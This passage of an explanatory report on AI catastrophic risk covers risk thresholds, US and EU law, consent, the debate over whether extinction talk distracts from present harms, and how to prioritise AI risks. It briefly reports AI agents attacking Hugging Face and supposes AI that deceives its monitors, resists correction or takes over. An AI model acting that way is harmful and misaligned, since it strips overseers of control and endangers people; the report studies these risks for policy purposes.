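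The group itself calls the 1% figure enormously high. It started by assuming that developing AI at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could lower this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread across three companies, the 40% came to roughly 1% a month each. The 1% is therefore an estimate of what one country could achieve alone, not of how much risk people should tolerate. The group also warns that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a government could misuse the system against companies it disliked.

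In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a government could promise both a monthly ceiling on risk and a limit on delay. The model covers the period between AI that can do all programming and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries the same 75% risk. The government promises to keep the risk below about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. It also promises to delay no stage of development by more than a year, so that a rival country cannot overtake.

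Without any safety research, the danger from the strongest AI model would be about 57 times the ceiling by the end of the period. Bringing it down to the ceiling would mean halving it almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. But if safety research is only half as productive as assumed, the work would take 34 months, and the government could not keep both promises under any plan.

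Spending a year on safety research alone and then developing AI on the original schedule can work. Computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed case, but customers get no service for 30 months.

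These results depend on the strong assumptions that companies obey the rules, assessors can measure the danger, lessons from early models still protect people from later ones, and the danger ends when the period does. Most importantly, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan takes the main figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements and does not present them as estimates.

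Monthly ceilings also allow risk to accumulate. In the model, if the risk stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than with no regulation. A limit on the total risk would avoid this, but it would require the same doubtful measurements.

### What security specialists would accept

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports a survey that asked 111 specialists how likely a catastrophe is and how much risk society should accept. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey between April and July 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

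The survey defined a catastrophe as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050, and 26% of respondents put the chance of one at 10% or more. When asked how much catastrophic risk was worth accepting for the benefits of American leadership in AI, 35% set the limit below 1%, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports in its announcement that 61% thought the risk was at or above their own limit. This is 61% of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 people. Of the 56, 45% gave an estimate in a higher range than their limit, and 16% gave both answers in the same range. Someone who estimated the risk at 2% and would accept 4% could therefore count as being at the limit. Only about 25 of the 111 respondents clearly thought the risk was higher than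 society should accept.

The sample isn't representative either. The researchers invited 350 people they found through professional contacts, and those most interested in AI risk may have been the most likely to reply. The survey is better evidence of how much specialists disagree about tolerable risk than of how many think AI has exceeded it. It also closed before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and some respondents might answer differently now.

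A 10% chance of 10 million deaths by 2050 gives the average person a risk of only about 1 in 190,000 a year, well below Britain's limit for individuals. A regulator who looked only at individual risk might therefore allow it. But it would exceed the limits set by the curves for large accidents, which is why regulators use both measures.

### What the law counts as catastrophic

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at 100 people, according to the California State Assembly. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight,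 or a model that evades its developer's control. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the definition excludes harm from information that was already public.

The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Large developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year, report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and protect whistleblowers (ZwillGen, 2025). The law would not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

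New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The European Union's AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths for what it calls "systemic risk". The term covers large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, including harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps companies comply and names four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the code agree to assess these risks, decide what level is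 acceptable and hold back a model that exceeds it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for these models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

All three sets of rules specify how bad an outcome has to be to be covered, but none sets a maximum probability. In 1976 the NRC's advisers proposed both for nuclear power. They wanted each reactor's yearly chance of an accident as serious as a mid-sized airliner crash to be below 1 in a million. California's threshold of 50 deaths is on a similar scale, but a developer can comply with the law without showing that the chance is below any particular figure. The European code goes further by requiring a decision about what risk is acceptable, but the company makes the initial decision.

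### Who may accept the risk?

People who drive to work choose a danger and get something in return, but someone who lives near a chemical plant may not have chosen either the danger or the benefit. British safety guidance makes a similar distinction. The highest risk of death it treats as tolerable is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers in dangerous jobs, but 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public on whom others impose a risk.

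An AI company that risks a global catastrophe imposes that risk on everyone. The physicist Arthur Compton faced a similar decision in 1942, when he had to consider whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to an account published in 1959, he would have stopped the work if the chance had been above about three in a million. That limit was far stricter than 1% a month, but a few people in a secret wartime project applied it on behalf of everyone else.

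Society could not function if every risk required the consent of everyone exposed to it. Each aircraft imposes a tiny risk on the people in the houses below, so a single objector could ground every flight. Societies usually rely instead on elected governments to limit risks and on compensation for those who are harmed. Neither works well for extinction, because most of the people at risk from an American company cannot vote in American elections, future generations cannot vote at all, and nobody would be left to receive compensation.

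The benefits are also unequal. A shareholder in an AI company could become extremely rich if AI succeeds, while a farmer in a poor country might gain little but face the same chance of death. Age and health also affect how much risk people would accept. A dying patient might accept a 10% risk for the chance of a cure, while the parents of a healthy child would probably refuse. Sharing the benefits more widely would be fairer, but companies would still be imposing the risk on people who had not agreed to it.

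The same objection applies to delay, because people who die waiting for a cure that AI could have found did not agree to wait. Someone who judges policies only by their results has to count those deaths as much as deaths caused by AI. Many others think it is worse to expose people to a new danger than to fail to rescue them from an old one, so they would demand a stronger reason for taking the risk than for postponing the benefit.

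Koessler and colleagues think that regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the limits. The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. Nuclear regulation provides a modest model. The NRC published proposed goals, invited comments and tested the goals for two years before adopting a final version. Specialists can estimate the risk and the cost of reducing it, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept.

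A national regulator still cannot represent people in other countries. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* proposes an agreement under which countries would pause AI development if their AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. This would involve more governments in the decision, but many countries have no such institute, and their citizens would have no say unless the treaty provided for it.

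## Does concern about catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Existing AI systems already harm people. In 2023 police in Detroit arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with, after facial recognition software wrongly picked out her photo. Criminals use AI voice imitations to steal people's savings, and some employers use AI to replace staff. Critics charge that talk of extinction draws attention, money and law away from harms like these, and that this suits AI companies. They argue that investors are attracted to a product that sounds powerful enough to end the world, and that politicians occupied with hypothetical systems aren't asking who should pay for the damage existing ones cause.

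The charge that concern about catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms became prominent in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) replied that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of other people's data, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. It also objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines.

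In June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's two main reasons. The first was that fear of all-powerful AI makes countries race to build it, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second was that a small circle of executives and technologists ends up dominating the discussion.

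In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), as summarised by Jaiswal (2025), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further. They trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any mental task) back to the eugenics movement, but they also make two practical points that don't depend on that history. The first is that a company that claims to protect humanity from a future machine can call itself a safety organisation while it sells unsafe products. The second is that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can say what people should and shouldn't use it for.

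The warnings of September 2026 revived the charge that concern about catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms. Within ten days of Coxon's resignation, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that constant focus on the end of the world had made matters worse. The science writer Philip Ball argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. In Jacobin, Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) called the warnings a bid for investment.

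Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) adds that exaggerating what AI can do encourages armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready. If warnings of extinction exaggerate AI's abilities, they could cause present harms as well as hide them. But a hospital that believes AI is dangerous also has a reason to keep it away from patients.

It is less clear that AI companies benefit from fear of their products. Swoboda and colleagues (one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute) point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that a company that frightens people invites regulation. The comparison is imperfect, because warning that an AI product is dangerous also advertises how powerful it is, and customers want powerful AI. Even if a company profits from a warning, the warning may still be true.

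### Three separate claims

Critics often run together three claims that need different evidence.

| What extinction talk is said to divert | What would support the claim |
|---|---|
| Public attention | People worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction, or the news covers those harms less |
| Money and research | Funders or researchers leave work on present harms for work on extinction |
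| Regulation | Legislators drop or weaken rules on present harms because they are busy with extinction |

Each case has to be compared with what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Interest in every kind of AI risk has grown since ChatGPT's release, so work on discrimination could have grown and still be smaller than it would have been otherwise.

### Public attention

The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi's (2025) *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in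 the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. The later experiments also asked how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on views of immediate harms was mixed:

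| Rating of immediate harms | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 result supports the crowding-out claim. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they corrected for the chance that some would seem true by luck. After that correction, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051, against 0.05), and it did not appear in the larger June experiment. Only the +0.18 in the table is clearly significant after the correction, and it is in the opposite direction. In the June experiment, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

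This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or fraud. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because each person read the headlines only once, in 2024. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas newspapers and ministers have time and space for only a few. And people who remain just as worried about fraud might still write to their representative about extinction instead.

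Hoes interprets the results cautiously, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim is untrue, because the experiments tested only the part of the claim about individuals.

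The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still treats the question as contested. According to the review, Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple effect on individuals but leaves open what institutions put on their agendas and what they fund. The review also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

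Campaigners may not have to choose between present harms and catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious tested messages on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the most persuasive case for safety rules started with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups can show which messages people liked, but not whether the talk of catastrophe drew attention away from present harms.

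Extinction has not dominated news coverage of AI. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used an AI model to classify the harms in 12,385 articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Depending on the country, 25% to 45% of the articles covered economic, social or environmental harms, 31% to 39% covered malicious use, and 16% to 26% covered discrimination and toxic content.

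The category that covers both loss of control and ordinary malfunctions had its highest share in Israel, at 21.4%. Within it, right-leaning American outlets tended to write about mass harm or extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. These shares can't show how much more coverage discrimination would have received without the talk of extinction. The sample also excludes paywalled articles and ends two years before the warnings of September 2026.

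### Money and research

People who make the charge about money often confuse spending on building AI with spending on preventing a catastrophe. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it excited investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. That is plausible, but the alarm could also have excited some investors further.

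Spending on preventing AI catastrophe has grown, to nearly $500 million a year from three private funders alone. But this growth doesn't show that work on AI's present harms lost money. A donor who funds catastrophe prevention instead of malaria nets, for example, takes nothing from research on discrimination.

Foundations that fund work on present harms did not stop doing so after the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. That August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. In November ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's current harms. These commitments make a sudden collapse in funding unlikely, but foundations often plan grants many months ahead, and a slower shift would not have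 been visible by then.

The claim that concern about catastrophe crowds out present harms is more plausible for researchers' time. A doctoral student who spends four years studying loss of control can't spend those years studying biased hiring software. There seems to be no systematic study of how many people have made that choice, or of what they would have worked on otherwise.

### Regulation

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears about human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. The committee didn't rule out a catastrophe. The article also argues that wealthy countries' focus on extinction overlooks people in poorer ones, such as Kenyans, who were already dealing with misinformation campaigns before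 large language models arrived.

Swoboda and colleagues examined what governments had done by 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses as well as extreme risks. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, partly because it did not cover smaller, specialised models that might do just as much harm. The critics' strongest example was Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where three of the four discussions of risk were about extreme dangers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global problems, much as climate summits don't focus on local air pollution.

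Some of this evidence is now out of date. California and New York have since passed laws on catastrophic risk, so legislators do spend time on it. But to show that this takes attention away from present harms, a critic would need evidence such as a bill on discrimination or surveillance that failed because its supporters had turned to extinction risks instead. President Trump revoked all of Biden's order in January 2025, including its provisions on both bias and extreme risks. This suggests that the obstacle to protecting people from present harms in that case was opposition to regulation in general, rather than concern about catastrophe.

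California's SB 53 is aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, so it does nothing about a wrongful arrest like Woodruff's. If politicians pass such a law and feel that they have dealt with AI, they could delay other rules without deciding to trade one for the other, which would make the diversion harder to detect.

### What AI researchers worry about

If fear of extinction had displaced other concerns anywhere, one might expect to see it among AI researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey that a University College London team ran between 20 June and 22 July 2024. The team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and 7,595 started the survey, a response rate of 7.6%. The analysis covers 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited, and 3,718 of them answered an open question about the one thing that worried them most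 about AI.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use (deliberate harm) | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment of humans | 1.0% |

These are ten of about 50 categories, and no single worry dominates. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should concentrate on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. When given a fixed list of harms, the researchers surveyed chose the same top three as the British public had in an earlier survey: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

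The 3% understates how many researchers were worried about a catastrophe. Ananya Karanam, who coded most of the answers, writes that it "doesn't tell the full story", because more people named the control or alignment of advanced AI (Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Adding alignment and disempowerment brings the total to at most 8.4%, since one answer could fall into several categories. Some who named malicious use may also have been thinking of biological weapons, but few specified the kind of misuse.

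Half of all respondents thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

This is consistent with the 2023 survey of AI authors, in which the median estimate was 5% for extinction or a similar outcome. That survey measured how likely respondents thought the outcome was, while the London team asked what worries people most. A homeowner may think there is a 5% chance that the house will one day burn down and still worry more about a leaking roof. Similarly, every researcher could put extinction at 5% without any of them naming it as their greatest worry.

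Together, the two results suggest that many researchers were unpersuaded by premises 3, 4 or 5 of the argument for priority, even if they accepted premise 2. A researcher who believed in a 5% chance of extinction, and who thought the size of the loss should decide what takes priority, would presumably name extinction, but few did. Some may think the danger is too distant to worry about or that nobody can prevent it, and others may not reason in terms of expected value at all.

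O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating AI researchers as if they had a special ability to predict the future. They also think asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. But their own question records only each person's greatest fear, so the answers don't distinguish someone whose second-greatest fear is extinction from someone who finds the idea ridiculous.

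The survey is also old. It was published in March 2026 but conducted in mid-2024, when most people knew AI as a chatbot. No group of AI agents had broken into a real company, and few people inside the leading companies had publicly put the chance of extinction above 10%. Repeating the survey today might give a quite different figure. It is still good evidence that, in 2024, a year of public warnings about extinction had not come to dominate most researchers' concerns. It can't show whether the warnings had more influence on ministers.

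### Measures that serve both aims

The usual reply is that people can care about both present and catastrophic harms. Price makes this reply to *Nature*'s editorial, arguing that whoever governs AI has to deal with both, and that focusing on only one would handicap them. Decisions made now can also limit what people can do later.

Present harms may make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems can worsen other existential risks, an idea close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. If so, work on present harms can also help prevent catastrophe. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argue that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

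Even the two sides of the 2023 dispute agreed on some measures. Gebru and colleagues supported the pause letter's proposal for marking synthetic media. They also wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to be accountable for what their products do. Seeing what went into a model would help people check for both biased data and dangerous knowledge.

Testing, incident reporting and liability can address both catastrophic risks and present harms, but only if legislators design them to. Testing whether a model helps people make weapons doesn't show whether it discriminates against loan applicants, but both tests can use the same legal right of access to the model and the same expert staff. A reporting system that covers only incidents with at least 50 deaths will miss wrongful arrests. A lower threshold of harm would include them, along with the small failures that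 may come before a large one.

Liability may have the widest reach, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent any kind of harm. Two-thirds of the researchers in the London survey agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. But the threat of a lawsuit is strongest for harms that a company could afford to pay for, and does little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the company many times over.

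In other cases the aims conflict. Most researchers in the same survey wanted advanced models to be open source. Openness lets outsiders look for bias and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology, which was one of Gebru and colleagues' main concerns. But it also lets anyone remove the safeguards against misuse, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The biosecurity experts' proposal to keep the most capable models private would lower the risk of an epidemic but leave more power with the companies.

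Privacy can similarly conflict with security. A company that wants to catch someone planning a biological attack has to scan its customers' conversations, and a government could use the same tools to look for dissidents. Swoboda and colleagues give the more ordinary example of cleaning toxic and biased material out of training data, which might be a high priority for someone concerned with discrimination but nearly useless to someone who fears that AI will escape human control.

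Budgets limit even the measures that both sides support. A regulator with 20 engineers has to decide how many will check hiring software and how many will test whether AI models help users with weapons.

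## Which AI risks should come first?

The same regulator also has to choose among the catastrophic risks. Its engineers could test whether models help people make weapons, look for signs that a system might escape control, or check whether a company has secretly trained a model to serve its chief executive. The largest risk may not be the best one to start with. If more work would barely reduce it, the engineers would prevent more harm by working on another.

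Suppose a war and an epidemic would each kill 100 million people. The war has a 10% chance of happening, and $1 billion of extra spending would lower that only to 9.9%. The epidemic has a 2% chance, and $1 billion would lower that to 1%. Spending the money on preventing the war would save 100,000 lives in expectation, while spending it on preventing the epidemic would save 1 million. The war should come first only if it would kill more than ten times as many people as the epidemic.

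Priorities can change as the work proceeds. If each further $1 billion halves the remaining risk of the epidemic, the second billion removes 0.5 percentage points, the third 0.25 and the fourth 0.125. A fifth would remove only about 0.06 points, but it could reduce the risk of war by 0.1 points, so it should go to preventing the war.

Charities that compare problems often reason this way. In 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, the non-profit, which advises people on their careers, looks for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. One can multiply these factors by defining them as follows:

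- *Scale*: the harm people would prevent by solving 1% of the problem, which depends on its severity and probability.
- *Tractability*: the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in effort would solve.
- *Neglectedness*: the percentage that an extra dollar would add to the present effort.

The product is the harm that an extra dollar prevents. An extra $1 million doubles the effort on a problem that now gets $1 million a year, but adds only 1% to one that already gets $100 million. Neglect is a poor guide by itself, though, since people may have left a problem alone because they can't do anything about it.

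80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on aligning and controlling AI, and only tens of people on each of many other AI risks. One more person adds about 0.1% to a field of 1,000 but 2% to a field of 50. Someone who thinks two risks are equally large and equally tractable should therefore join the smaller field.

### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* compares 24 AI risks on a single scale, from discrimination to misalignment. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed every round.

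For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The fourth level, "severe", covered up to a million deaths or losses of up to $10 billion. Examples of the "catastrophic" level included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once for "business as usual", with no new precautions against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with practical and cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments.

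| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, hacking and self-copying, which could cause mass harm through misuse or malfunction. "Competitive dynamics" means races that lead companies or countries to release unsafe systems. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations, and no risk fell below 5%.

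The second column is a better guide than the first to where effort would help. The chances of catastrophe from competitive dynamics and from dangerous capabilities each fell by about ten percentage points, although the chance from competitive dynamics started five points lower. The chance from power centralisation fell by only seven points. One expert called power centralisation perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

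But these falls don't show which risk should get the next dollar. The researchers described the mitigations only briefly, so each expert may have imagined different policies, and nobody estimated what those policies would cost. Higher risks also have more room to fall. The researchers acknowledge that they did not ask which measures would work or how tractable each risk is.

The threshold for a catastrophe is also loose. A loss of $100 billion could occur without a single death, while permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, as the researchers point out. (They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already do that much damage every year.) The 18% for power centralisation and the 21% for weapons may therefore refer to events of very different sizes. By comparison, forecasters had put the chance of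 an event killing about 800 million people by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%.

Nobody has checked these experts' forecasts against results. They specialise in AI risks, some volunteered for the study, and each rated only the risks they knew, which may be the ones that worry them most. The averages also have wide 95% intervals, 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation, so the study can't establish which risk is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

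The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of at least 10%. The study did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and its researchers warn against inferring it from these figures. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, that chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But the categories overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and one catastrophe may make another more likely.

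The researchers also let each expert choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities, which had the highest chance of a catastrophe, tied for fourth with the loss of a shared sense of reality, at 21.6%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in concern but only 20th in severity. The experts may have given more weight to familiar dangers outside their own field, or to harms that the severity scale measured poorly. A government that set its priorities by the experts' concerns would get a different list from one that used their severity ratings.

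### What safety leaders wanted more of

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the people due to attend, who were leading figures in that field and in AI safety. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The estimates varied widely, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

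The organisers asked where people working on these risks should direct more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Preventing people from using AI to take over scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Efforts to make the long-term future good, beyond avoiding disaster, scored +0.51. Preventing a takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. Respondents could also choose up to three kinds of work that deserved much more money, and they chose advocacy and policy most often. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14.

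A leader could consider misaligned AI the largest danger and still send the next researcher elsewhere, because far more people already work on it, so these answers don't imply that most of the leaders think the danger is small. Those who put even odds on AI being able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2032 tended to want more work on misalignment than those who expected it later. If powerful AI is close, there may be little time left to learn how to control it.

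One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of beliefs, given them memos in which prominent members of the group called for more work on human takeovers, and then reported their agreement as a finding. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos got the most attention, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. This addresses the concern about the memos but not the one about who was invited. Respondents may also have read the question differently, with some asking for more of everything and others assuming a fixed budget. The survey is useful evidence of what one influential group would do next, but much weaker evidence of whether the group is right.

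### Prevent loss of control first

The best argument for this strategy is that a loss of control could be permanent. Unlike an epidemic, an AI with its own goals might deliberately resist every attempt to correct it. If it were also more capable than people, they might never regain control. This is why Christiano expects the loss to be permanent if people build superintelligence without better alignment.

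Whether people can control AI also affects the other risks. Governments and companies increasingly want to use AI to find security flaws, screen DNA orders and monitor other AI systems, and they can't rely on those defences if the AI may deceive them. If AI soon takes over AI research, each generation could pass its faults on to the next. On this view, control should come first, and other problems can wait until people have AI systems they can trust.

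80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks a takeover by power-seeking AI as the most pressing problem, even though it considers work on power concentration far more neglected. This is consistent with the method, because a large enough problem can rank first even if it is less neglected. But the ranking depends on a high value for *C* in Bengio's formula, and anyone who agrees with Thorstad that the case for this risk is weak has little reason to put it first. The ranking also relies on a guess about tractability, because no one knows how much an extra year of research would reduce the risk.

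### Guard against misuse and seizure of power first

People already make weapons, hack networks and stage coups, so this strategy doesn't depend on any theory about what goals AI systems will have. For some kinds of misuse, defenders also know what to do. The biosecurity experts expected safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk from AI, and nobody has a comparable estimate for research on superintelligence.

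It is less clear whether this kind of work needs more people. One person at the summit expected national security agencies to deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism, and wanted outside groups to concentrate on authoritarian rule, which those agencies are more likely to cause than prevent. 80,000 Hours lists engineered pandemics and extreme power concentration among its core problems, but catastrophic misuse of AI among its "emerging priorities".

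The case for prioritising seizures of power is that few people work on preventing them. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours counts a few dozen people working to prevent AI from concentrating power. As of September 2025, it knew of only one public round of grants for such work, worth $4 million. Almost everyone has an interest in preventing a seizure of power, including most powerful people, who would lose out if a rival took everything. *AI-enabled coups*, a post that introduced the report by Davidson and colleagues, adds that the danger of a coup might persuade people to slow AI down even if they doubt that machines will turn against them.

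The post argues that the work is worthwhile even if a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A commenter objected that a human takeover might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race to build the technology. Suppose an AI takeover would cause a loss of 100 and a human takeover a loss of 10. If AI has a 20% chance of taking over when no human does, stopping a human takeover replaces a loss of 10 with an expected loss of 20. Stopping it would reduce the expected loss only if the chance of an AI takeover were below 10%.

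This calculation assumes that a coup would remove the danger from AI, which is doubtful. The race between countries could continue. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that AIs that seized a country and handed it to the person who ordered the coup would probably be obedient, so the risk of an AI takeover would already have been low. Many of the measures help against both dangers. An audit can find hidden goals in an AI whether a chief executive put them there or they arose by accident in training.

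Efforts to prevent a seizure of power can backfire. 80,000 Hours warns that publicising the danger could inspire ambitious people to attempt one, or lead rival groups to try to seize power before the others do. Closer government oversight makes a coup by a company harder but may make one by officials easier. A huge, neglected problem can still offer few good uses for additional funding, and for now 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly.

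Reducing the risk of misuse can also conflict with reducing the risk of a seizure of power. The proposal to keep the most capable models private, for example, could limit misuse but make it easier for those who control the models to seize power. Giving legislators and independent auditors access, without releasing the models to the public, would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

### Build resilience across all risks

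Narayanan and Kapoor reject organising policy around a single catastrophe. In their 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, through gradual adoption that people and institutions can shape. They therefore want governments to concentrate on resilience, by preparing now to limit the damage from events they can't foresee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts resilience measures by whether they resist a shock, keep essential services running during it, help people recover, or adapt society to the next one.

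Resilience is attractive because one measure can reduce several risks, and nobody has to predict which catastrophe will happen. Suppose there are five separate catastrophes, each with a 2% chance and the same death toll. A measure that cuts each chance by a tenth removes one percentage point in total, the same as halving the chance of one catastrophe.

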